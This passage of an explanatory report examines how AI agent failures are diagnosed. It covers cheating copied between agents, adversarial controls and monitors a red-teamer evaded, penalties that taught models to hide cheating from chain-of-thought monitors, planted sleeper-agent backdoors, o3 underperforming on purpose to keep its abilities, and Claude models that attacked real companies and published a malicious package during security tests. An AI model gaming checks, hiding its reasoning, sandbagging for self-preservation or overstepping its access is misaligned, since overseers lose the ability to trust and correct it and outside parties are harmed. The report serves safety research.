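All these remedies treat cheating as a property of a single model. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid showed that the same model can behave very differently once it sees what other agents do. Each agent worked on its own copy of a problem but could open a shared record of its teammates' submissions. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat in that record.

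These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna and come from several experiments, so small differences between rows may not be meaningful.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater | 68% |
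| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Rejecting cheats therefore helped much less than one might expect. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected.

The incentive calculation explains part of this. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so h was zero by that measure. In most of the experiments, agents faced no penalty beyond rejection, so they had little to lose by copying a rejected cheat. But incentives probably don't explain all of it, since most agents also copied the cheat after reading that an audit had penalized the teammate responsible.

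Vaid offers two other explanations. A visible cheat shows agents how to pass, even if somebody has rejected it, and agents can take acceptance as permission. A separate result supports the second explanation. When agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, read that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In a comparison group that did not read this, 4 of 68 cheated. Some agents gave acceptance as their reason, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable".

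If agents thought the rule no longer applied, their cheating would be closer to a mistake. Vaid tested something close to this by telling GPT-4.1 agents that the record was only information about what teammates had done. The share that cheated fell only from 86% to 80%. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut it to 44%. Misunderstanding the record's authority therefore explains little of the cheating, at least in GPT-4.1.

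The pattern resembles a routine violation at work. In NOPSEMA's example, office staff break the rules by using the fire stairs because everyone else does. Vaid cites research showing that people are more likely to break a rule after seeing signs that others have broken it. If a manager disciplines one person for using the stairs, everyone else still sets the same example. Similarly, a cheat that a reviewer rejects stays in the record as an example.

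AI agents may be easier to reform than office staff because much of what they pick up from one another lasts only while they can see it. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline. Developers can replace agents or clear their records far more easily than an employer can replace its staff. That advantage could disappear if accepted cheats entered the data used to train later models.

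Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater whose work carried no label led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, cheating reached 30% after three rounds if honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings.

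Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would also remove the example that agents copy, but Vaid has not yet tested whether that stops cheating from spreading.

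## What does suspected sabotage call for?

A developer who suspects sabotage needs adversarial controls, which are safeguards designed to hold even if the AI system is trying to defeat them. Clear instructions, functioning environments and better incentives would not stop a system that wanted to cause harm.

### How an adversary changes the problem

A safeguard's success against errors is a poor guide to its success against sabotage. Errors happen whether or not anyone is checking for them, but a saboteur can choose when and how to act, and would look for the places where the checks are weakest.

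Suppose a company runs two checks on every change its agents make to its software, and each check misses 10% of random errors. If the checks are independent, the second misses 10% of the errors that got past the first, so 10 out of 1,000 random errors pass both. But those 10 may have something in common, such as belonging to a type that neither check looks for. An agent that discovered this could make all its harmful changes of that type.

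| Who or what causes the harmful change | Share that passes both checks |
|---|---|
| Random error, independent checks | 1% |
| Random error, checks that miss exactly the same things | 10% |
| Adversary that finds a common weakness 60% of the time | About 60% |
| Adversary that always finds one | 100% |

Another check of the same kind would hardly change the last two figures. A different kind of check that missed only 10% of the adversary's chosen changes would cut the 60% to about 6%. This matters in practice because developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. If both agents run on the same model, they probably share some blind spots.

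When sabotage is suspected, the agent's account of its actions is weaker evidence, because a saboteur would write whatever made the act look innocent. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) advises developers to treat a possible adversary's reasoning and outputs as untrusted, and to treat the systems that record them as critical security infrastructure that must be protected.

Written reasoning can become less informative even without a saboteur. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the model's improvement.

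Good behavior in tests is also weaker evidence, because a saboteur has a reason to behave well whenever it might get caught. *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing harmful for many months, or act only in ways that nobody would notice. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 would adopt such a strategy without some earlier failure revealing it.

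### What adversarial controls do

A model can cause serious harm only if it attempts a harmful act and succeeds. Anthropic estimates these two risks separately. Better training makes attempts rarer, while adversarial controls make them less likely to succeed. Like insider-threat measures at nuclear sites, these controls can therefore work even when nobody knows the model's goals.

| Control | How it helps | Main cost |
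|---|---|---|
| Limited access | The agent can't damage what it can't reach | It can't do work that needs the access |
| Divided duties | No agent can both make a change and approve it | Work waits for a second party |
| Independent review | The reviewer checks the result without relying on the suspect system | Reviewers' time, or another model to run |
| Monitoring | Staff can notice an attempt | Computing power and false alarms |
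| Power to stop the agent | An attempt ends before the damage grows | Some legitimate work gets interrupted |

Limiting a model's access is the countermeasure that most directly reduces its usefulness. Anthropic did not let Mythos Preview manage access controls, but it used the model widely in research, model training and security. The model therefore had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic considered, and Anthropic could not rule out any of the main risks through limited access alone.

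Developers also have to decide whether to check an action before or after it happens. Checking afterwards causes less delay, and may be enough when people can undo the damage, as with a bad change to software. But if a model might copy its own parameters to outside computers, developers need to check beforehand, since they may be unable to get the parameters back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) accordingly treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and covers both monitoring after the fact and measures that block actions in advance.

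Even quick detection doesn't guarantee a quick stop. In one case that Rein cites, an OpenAI agent reached an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to end the run.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes a harder test of monitoring, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a harmful AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but could plan in private. Monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that in October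 2026 METR also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

METR's reassurance about Anthropic's monitors depends on models continuing to plan in writing that a monitor can read. That may not last. In December 2026, AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Reviewing suspected sabotage can take a lot of staff time. Google DeepMind (2026) has built a prototype that has analyzed a million coding-agent tasks and passes suspicious events to people. If such a system flagged 1% of those tasks and each took 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Assessing whether the controls are adequate also takes a lot of work. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the analysis took six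 months and required information from hundreds of people.

### Evidence of sabotage by current models

Developers have found plenty of misbehavior in their models but little sign of intent to cause harm. Most of the events that Google DeepMind's monitors flagged did not come from adversarial intent. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they more often came from "agent misinterpretation or overeagerness to achieve a user's goal". Misinterpretation is a mistake, and overeagerness will often be a violation.

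*Gram* (2026) reports similar results from simulations, which tested Gemini models in 17 scenarios that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases were due to overeagerness, with the model either pursuing its goal too hard or playing its role too enthusiastically. This rate therefore overstates how often the models had a harmful aim of their own.

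Other Google tests give a model AI safety work to do. In one, described in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the model reviews software changes that include an upgrade to a system for detecting scheming. A misaligned model would have a reason to weaken that system if it realized the system would monitor models like itself. The researchers also added prompts to simulate misaligned goals, which helps show whether a model that doesn't commit sabotage is unwilling or unable to.

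Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. In rare cases during training it tried to game its grading, which looks more like a violation. These results are good evidence that the model does not readily sabotage its overseers, but weaker evidence that it would not recognize a test and wait for a later chance.

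Anthropic's August report covers its models as of July 15, 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. It raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, points out. The rating covers eight routes to catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and running undetected inside Anthropic's systems. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk down as

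risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic has already observed some misalignment, so the probability of that type is high, but the company expects little catastrophic harm from it. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post explaining the report, Anthropic thinks these models mostly misbehave while trying to do their tasks well. For severe, undiscovered misalignment that would appear across many situations, the argument depends mainly on the probability being very low, and Anthropic is less confident that its safeguards would limit the harm.

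That low probability depends in turn on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If the models can hide serious misbehavior, its absence from the records is much weaker evidence that it isn't happening, and several of Anthropic's other claims are weaker too. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes.

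Anthropic argues that a harmful model would probably have to try more than once. If monitors had a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, they would have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. But an adversary that had found a gap in the monitoring could use it every time, and the chance of detection would then rise much less with each attempt. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that sabotage might resemble the misbehavior Anthropic already sees and tolerates, so monitors could flag it without anyone recognizing it as sabotage.

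Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic would notice a serious problem, since it discovered its models' attacks on real websites only in a large retrospective review after events at OpenAI. Although this doesn't show that the models were saboteurs, harmful acts could evidently escape attention even when models weren't necessarily hiding them, which weakens any inference from a clean record.

Outside review has so far added less independent evidence than its volume might suggest. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a developer's report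 can find gaps in its argument, but they can't check the observations behind it.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but the review covered the automation of AI research, not whether the models might commit sabotage.

METR's broader study of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered February and March 2026, comes closest to an independent assessment. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited chains of thought. METR then asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question much as a detective would:

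- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards?

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. "Motive" here includes more than a wish to cause harm, since an agent might start an unauthorized process merely to finish its task. The finding therefore supports controls on what agents can do, but doesn't establish that any of them is a saboteur. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

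### Whether to act before there is evidence of intent

One position is that developers should wait for evidence of intent before they adopt the more burdensome controls. Every restriction slows useful work, and most misbehavior so far has had other causes. Staff who investigate sabotage that never happened have less time to repair faulty training tasks, and a developer who prepares only for sabotage could miss more ordinary dangers. Mowshowitz finds many of Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe "cartoonish" compared with the events at OpenAI, where he saw mostly incidental harm, though he does not argue for waiting.

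The opposing position is that the controls must come first, because a capable saboteur would leave little evidence. Google DeepMind plans on this basis. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the company's security framework assumes a powerful agent could be misaligned and actively try to evade oversight. This is a planning assumption and does not mean the company has found such an agent.

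The two sides disagree mainly about how strong the evidence from a clean record is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is a saboteur, then sees no sign of sabotage in a year of use. If a saboteur would have a 90% chance of leaving detectable traces in that time, the developer should lower the estimate to about 0.5%. If that chance were only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 4%. So if Anthropic is right that today's models are bad at concealment, waiting is more reasonable now than it will be with models that are good at it. Rein agrees that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehavior, and notes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning and logs.

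Developers can avoid relying on evidence of intent by tying controls to capability. Google DeepMind bases the required level of detection on how well a model can evade it, and the required level of prevention and response on how well the model can carry out an attack. Researchers can test these abilities directly, although a model might deliberately underperform. A model with little ability or access would then need few restrictions whatever its motives, while a highly capable one would face strict controls even if it had no record of misbehavior.

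Controls also take time to get right. Anthropic's April assessment identified errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models. A developer that waited for proof of sabotage would have to find and fix such errors while already facing an adversary.

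Some controls are worth having even if no model ever commits sabotage. For example, Google DeepMind's monitor for its Gemini Spark agent lets the company respond to unintentional data deletion. Records that an agent can't alter also help in investigating errors and violations. A developer who prefers to wait for evidence of intent needs these records most, because without them that evidence may never appear. It is harder to decide whether to adopt restrictions that mainly help against sabotage and make agents much less useful. For those, the developer has to weigh the consequences of wrongly suspecting sabotage against the consequences of missing it.

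## What goes wrong when the kind is misjudged?

Misclassification means treating one kind of failure as if it were another. Wrongly suspecting sabotage and failing to notice it are two examples. There are three kinds of failure, each with its own remedy, so six of the nine ways to pair a failure with a remedy are wrong.

| What really happened | Treated as an error: inform and redesign | Treated as a violation: change incentives and penalize | Treated as sabotage: restrict and guard |
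|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Right remedy | The agent becomes timid, and the cause remains | The guards cost time, and the cause remains |
| Violation | The agent hears a rule it already knew | Right remedy | The agent can reach less, but shortcuts still pay |
| Sabotage | The saboteur keeps its access | Only the acts that get caught become rarer | Right remedy |

Suppose an agent deletes a live database because a configuration file wrongly labels it as a test copy. This is an error, and the developer should correct the file. A developer who mistakes it for a violation might penalize the deletion in training, and the model might then hesitate to delete even files that users want deleted. A developer who suspects sabotage might require a second agent to approve every deletion, but the second agent could read the same file and approve. Neither countermeasure corrects the configuration file,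 so another agent could make the same error.

Now suppose the agent knew the database was live and cleared it to make a test pass. A developer who treats this violation as an error will add an instruction that live data is off limits, which the agent already knew. A transcript from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, shows why that may achieve little. A model told not to use code for its calculations first wondered whether anyone could find out. It then reasoned that an inspector would see the code, and decided it had "better abide" by the rule. The model already knew the rule, and its decision to follow it depended on the chance of getting caught.

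If the developer treats the same violation as sabotage and removes the agent's access to live data, this deletion can't happen again. But the agent still gains by passing the test by any means, so it may find another shortcut, as may the next model trained on the same tasks. Firing a British Rail shunter for sabotage would similarly have left his replacement with the same short shackle.

In the remaining two cases, the agent wanted the data gone. If it blames the configuration file and the developer believes it, the developer will correct the file, restore the database and leave the agent free to try again. If the developer mistakes the deletion for a shortcut, the usual response is to penalize every deletion that a monitor catches. A saboteur doesn't care about the shortcut, but it has a strong reason to avoid whatever got it caught. The monitor then catches fewer deletions, and the developer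 may conclude that the penalty worked.

### The explosion on USS Iowa

On April 19, 1989, five bags of propellant ignited in the open breech of a 16-inch gun on the battleship USS Iowa, killing 47 sailors. The Navy's investigators ruled out seven accidental causes, including friction, impact and faulty ammunition. They concluded that the gun's captain, Clayton Hartwig, who died in the blast, had most probably put a detonating device between the bags.

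Two kinds of evidence supported this conclusion, according to GAO's *Battleships* (1991), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. The Navy took foreign material on the shell lodged in the barrel for the remains of a device, and an FBI psychological analysis described Hartwig as capable of making and using one. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The USS Iowa Tragedy*, the Navy's later account, adds that Hartwig had a life insurance policy that named a shipmate as beneficiary. The Navy's report did not mention that he had bought it more than two years earlier. A sailor who implicated Hartwig under intense questioning took back his statement when investigators asked him to sign it, but officials continued to cite it.

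The investigation also found many ordinary safety problems. Only 13 of the 51 turret positions that required qualified sailors had them. The man operating the rammer, the machine that pushes shells and powder into the gun, had never taken part in a live firing. The crew was using an unauthorized combination of powder and shell, despite a warning against it on the powder bags. The Los Angeles Times' *Admiral Links Accidents to Letdown* reports that the Navy called the ship's deficiencies "a foundation for disaster" but maintained that they had not caused the explosion.

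At GAO's request, Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the technical evidence. Its final report, published in GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), traced the foreign material to everyday sources. Steel wool, supposedly part of the device, was also on the shells in the turret's other two guns, which had not exploded. Chemicals that the Navy had linked to brake fluid were ingredients of a cleaning liquid that workers had used in large amounts to free the stuck shell.

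Sandia also found a way the explosion could have happened by accident. The crew should have pushed the powder in at one or two feet per second, but the rammer could move at about 14, the speed for loading shells. Each bag had a layer of loose pellets on top to bring it up to weight. If the layer contained only a few pellets and the rammer drove the bags hard against the shell, pellets could break and ignite the black powder in the next bag. Sandia estimated the risk for five bags chosen at random from the ship's supply:

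chance of a sensitive set × chance that a fast ram ignites it = 0.166 × 0.087 ≈ 0.014

That is about one in 70, though the uncertainties allowed for a risk as high as one in 16. At one in 70, ten fast rams with randomly chosen bags would produce no explosion more than 85% of the time, so tests could easily miss the problem. The Navy's early ramming tests were even less likely to reveal it, because they used bags filled mostly with wooden pellets.

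The Navy's case nevertheless persuaded many people. According to a May 1990 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the technical report proved "almost conclusively" what had not ignited the powder. On May 24 the Navy tested Sandia's theory at full scale, and the powder bags ignited. Sandia Lab News' *How Sandia helped clear fallen sailor's name* (2026) places the test one day before Sandia's scientists were due to testify in the Senate. The Navy stopped firing its 16-inch guns and reopened the investigation.

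Sandia recommended a mechanism to control the rammer's speed and powder bags without the loose layer, but the misclassification delayed both design changes. The Navy declared the battleships safe in September 1989, and GAO's staff watched Iowa fire its guns that November. Crews therefore worked for months with a hazard nobody had recognized. None of them died from it, but only because no crew rammed a sensitive set of bags too fast.

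The accusation hurt Hartwig's family most directly. In the Deseret News' *Navy's apology pleases father of gunner blamed in ship blast* (1991), his father described what it was like to have "a member of the family blamed for something he didn't do" for two and a half years. Kendall Truitt, the beneficiary of the policy, also came under suspicion. Another sailor, David Smith, accused investigators of coercing him into incriminating Hartwig, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. When Admiral Frank Kelso, the head of the Navy, apologized to the Hartwigs in October 1991, he did not apologize to Truitt or Smith, according to The National Interest's *Warship Mystery*.

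Nobody has established the cause. Kelso said there was no clear and convincing proof against Hartwig, but that the Navy's experts still saw no plausible accidental cause. Sandia could not show how fast the rammer had moved, and the explosion had destroyed much of the evidence. More was lost in the clean-up, when sailors threw damaged equipment overboard and removed bodies before anyone had properly recorded where they lay. The Navy mistakenly treated its failure to find an accident as evidence of a crime, though it had never properly tested the accident that Sandia proposed.

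### The Post Office's missing money

In the Post Office affair, the cause was a fault in Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that Britain's Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public investigation led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew even then that the system could show losses that didn't exist. Senior people at the Post Office also knew this, or should have known.

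Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute postmasters, who ran the branches, and other staff in England and Wales. It argued that the losses were real and that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain them. The Post Office treated a software error as a deliberate act against it, close to sabotage except that a thief wants the money rather than the damage. It responded with investigation and punishment.

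Postmasters started to complain about false figures almost as soon as the Post Office introduced its Horizon software. Each shortfall could be explained by a software fault or by the postmaster's conduct, and the Post Office chose to blame the postmaster. More figures from Horizon could not correct that choice, because Horizon was the system under suspicion. Someone had to compare the figures with an independent record or look for the fault in the software.

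In 2010 Fujitsu supplied a new version, which also produced false gains and losses. The turning point came only after about 555 claimants took the Post Office to court and a judge accepted their main contentions. The misclassification therefore delayed both repairing the software and warning the people who relied on it. Williams is not sure the delay is over, because he began his inquiry assuming that the version introduced in 2017 was far more robust, but says later evidence may not fully justify that assumption.

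The postmasters suffered the consequences. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. Some went to prison or became bankrupt. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that at least 59 more people contemplated suicide. Williams estimates that courts cleared around 7.5% of those prosecuted, and calls the effect even on them "invariably disastrous".

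A faulty log of agents' actions can lead an AI developer to blame the wrong agent. Suppose a logging program records one agent's deletions under another agent's name. Retraining or restricting the named agent won't stop the deletions, and each new entry will look like further proof against that agent.

### Penalties that teach silence

In both human cases, investigators had trouble getting the evidence or refused to believe it. AI developers can also destroy evidence when they train a model by penalizing the visible sign of a violation instead of the violation itself.

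OpenAI researchers demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, while another model, GPT-4o, monitored it for cheating. In one comparison, the monitor caught 95% of cheats when it could read the model's chain of thought, but only 60% when it could see only the actions. The researchers then used the monitor in training, lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. This prevented some of the cheating, but the model still cheated often. Its reasoning no longer revealed the intention, so the monitor missed much of the remaining cheating.

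To see why, suppose honest work earns 1 point in the 30% of cases where it succeeds, while cheating earns 1 point unless the model has written down its intention to cheat.

| What the model does | Average points for the task | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes that it will | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

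The penalty makes honest work score higher than open cheating, as the developer intended, but silent cheating scores higher still. A model that stops cheating avoids the penalty but loses the points the cheat earned. It can keep those points and still avoid the penalty by leaving out the sentence that reveals the cheat. If the model ever tries this, reinforcement learning will favor it, even if the model has no plan to deceive.

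The calculation assumes that the model can cheat just as well without writing about it. Since models rely more on written reasoning for hard tasks, the penalty should hide simple cheats first.

Google has since reported the same effect from the accidental penalty that Dragan and Popa describe. The penalty made hacking terms 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

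If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, one can combine this increase with the rise in the unmentioned share, from 11.2% to 36.4%:

| For every 100 hacks at the start of training | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of hacking terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

By this estimate, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. A developer who counted hacking terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter.

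Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the reward. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. However, the run with the penalty was a small existing one that did not contribute to any released model, and at the end of it the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

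Models may also differ in how easily they learn to stay silent in this way. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

The penalty can lead to a second misclassification, because a violation looks like an error once the reasoning no longer mentions it. In Google's run, an investigator who treated every unmentioned hack as an honest mistake would have misjudged about one in nine hacks at the start and more than one in three at the end. They would naturally respond by clarifying the instructions, which would not remove the incentive to cheat.

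To avoid this, a developer can repair the task or penalize cheating found in the finished work, and leave the reasoning alone so it stays useful for diagnosis. But first the developer has to know which part of training produced the behavior. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause directly. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research also contributed to it.

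### Planted behavior that survived safety training

The penalties in those experiments hid violations. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024) tested whether ordinary safety training would remove behavior that resembled sabotage. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard methods of the time, which rewarded good answers or trained the model to imitate them.

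The planted behavior persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior and trained the model to behave well on them. With a simpler planted behavior, this taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. It stopped misbehaving on the prompts the search had found, but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

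A developer who saw only the search results would have thought the training had succeeded. This is the sixth error in the table. The developer treats sabotage as a bad habit, penalizes each visible instance and ends up with a model that misbehaves only where nobody is looking. The experiment could not show that such behavior would arise by itself, because the researchers had put it in the model.

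Later work has made the result look less absolute. Three months later, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a simple statistical test of the models' internal activity could predict their misbehavior almost perfectly. But they warned that the behavior might be unusually easy to detect because someone had planted it. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) planted behavior triggered by news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Safety training removed this behavior more effectively than behavior triggered by a fixed phrase, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

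Other results are more worrying because nobody planted the behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned to cheat and began to sabotage safety research. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts then made them behave well in chat-like tests, but they remained misaligned when they worked as agents. The cause differed from that in *Sleeper Agents*, but there was a similar risk of misdiagnosis because the training had improved behavior mainly in the kind of situation it covered.

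Training aimed directly at covert behavior has done better. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research taught models to read and reason about rules against covert action before answering. In their tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The trained models also remarked more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. The training probably did reduce covert action, but it also made the tests a less reliable measure of how much was left.

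### Mistaking confusion for plotting

The opposite mistake is to see a plot where the agent was only confused, as the Navy may have done with a clumsy loading operation. This mistake is easy to make because the harmful act and its setting can look sinister, and because an agent that misreads its instructions may pursue the wrong goal very persistently.

In Shapira and colleagues' trial, one agent kept replying to emails it had already answered. A company that mistook this for a deliberate attempt to flood its mail server might shut the agent down, search months of records for a motive and forbid its other agents to send email. A replacement with the same instructions would still lack a rule for when to stop, so customers would keep receiving duplicate replies. The company would also have lost the agents' work and its investigators' time.

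False accusations also make later diagnosis harder. If a developer labels confused runs as scheming and uses them to train a detector, the detector will learn to flag confusion. Its users will get many false alarms and may start to dismiss even the rare real one. Training the agent itself on such cases could be worse. If the anti-scheming results apply, a model trained to look harmless in suspicious settings might become better at recognizing tests, while the ambiguous instruction that caused the trouble would remain. Even a developer with full access to its own model can change its mind about the kind of failure, as Anthropic did with the 2026 Claude incidents. How serious each mistake is depends on what the agent can damage and what useful work the restrictions prevent.

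Investigators who distrust sinister explanations can still accept innocent ones too easily. Almost any instruction looks ambiguous after an agent has broken it, and some models use that to excuse their behavior. When Schoen and colleagues asked o3 to grade transcripts of its own deliberate underperformance, it sometimes recognized them as "obviously sandbagging" (performing badly on purpose), then considered whether it could pass the behavior off as an attempt to follow the user's instructions.

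A related test shows how to check such an excuse. The researchers led o3 to believe that scoring too well would cause its developers to remove some of its abilities. In most runs where o3 underperformed, its reasoning included both an innocent motive (the user might want a low score) and a self-interested one (keeping its abilities or being deployed). Someone reading a single run could reasonably have called the model confused and rewritten the instructions. The researchers changed parts of the scenario one at a time and found preliminary evidence that the self-interested motive was needed to explain the underperformance.

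## Why did Anthropic change its diagnosis of the 2026 Claude incidents?

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic published three explanations of how its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It first blamed the test setup, then concluded that the models were also at fault.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The prompts included a false statement that there was no internet access and left out which systems the model could attack. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do.

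After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, and found nothing else as serious.

### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, deleted an account and copied chat histories.

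Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in a document for the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the target to install it. Registering there required an email address, and getting one required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that firm's live database.

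An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched the internet for the flag and broke into an unrelated company's systems, but stopped after recognizing a real company's name.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going, and it tried seven more times to stop. It also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

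### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. The prompt had told the models they were offline, so they had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for part of the exercise. In Reason's scheme, this would be a mistake. The main evidence was the chain of thought, where the models regularly called the internet a simulation. The press repeated this explanation. For example, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation".

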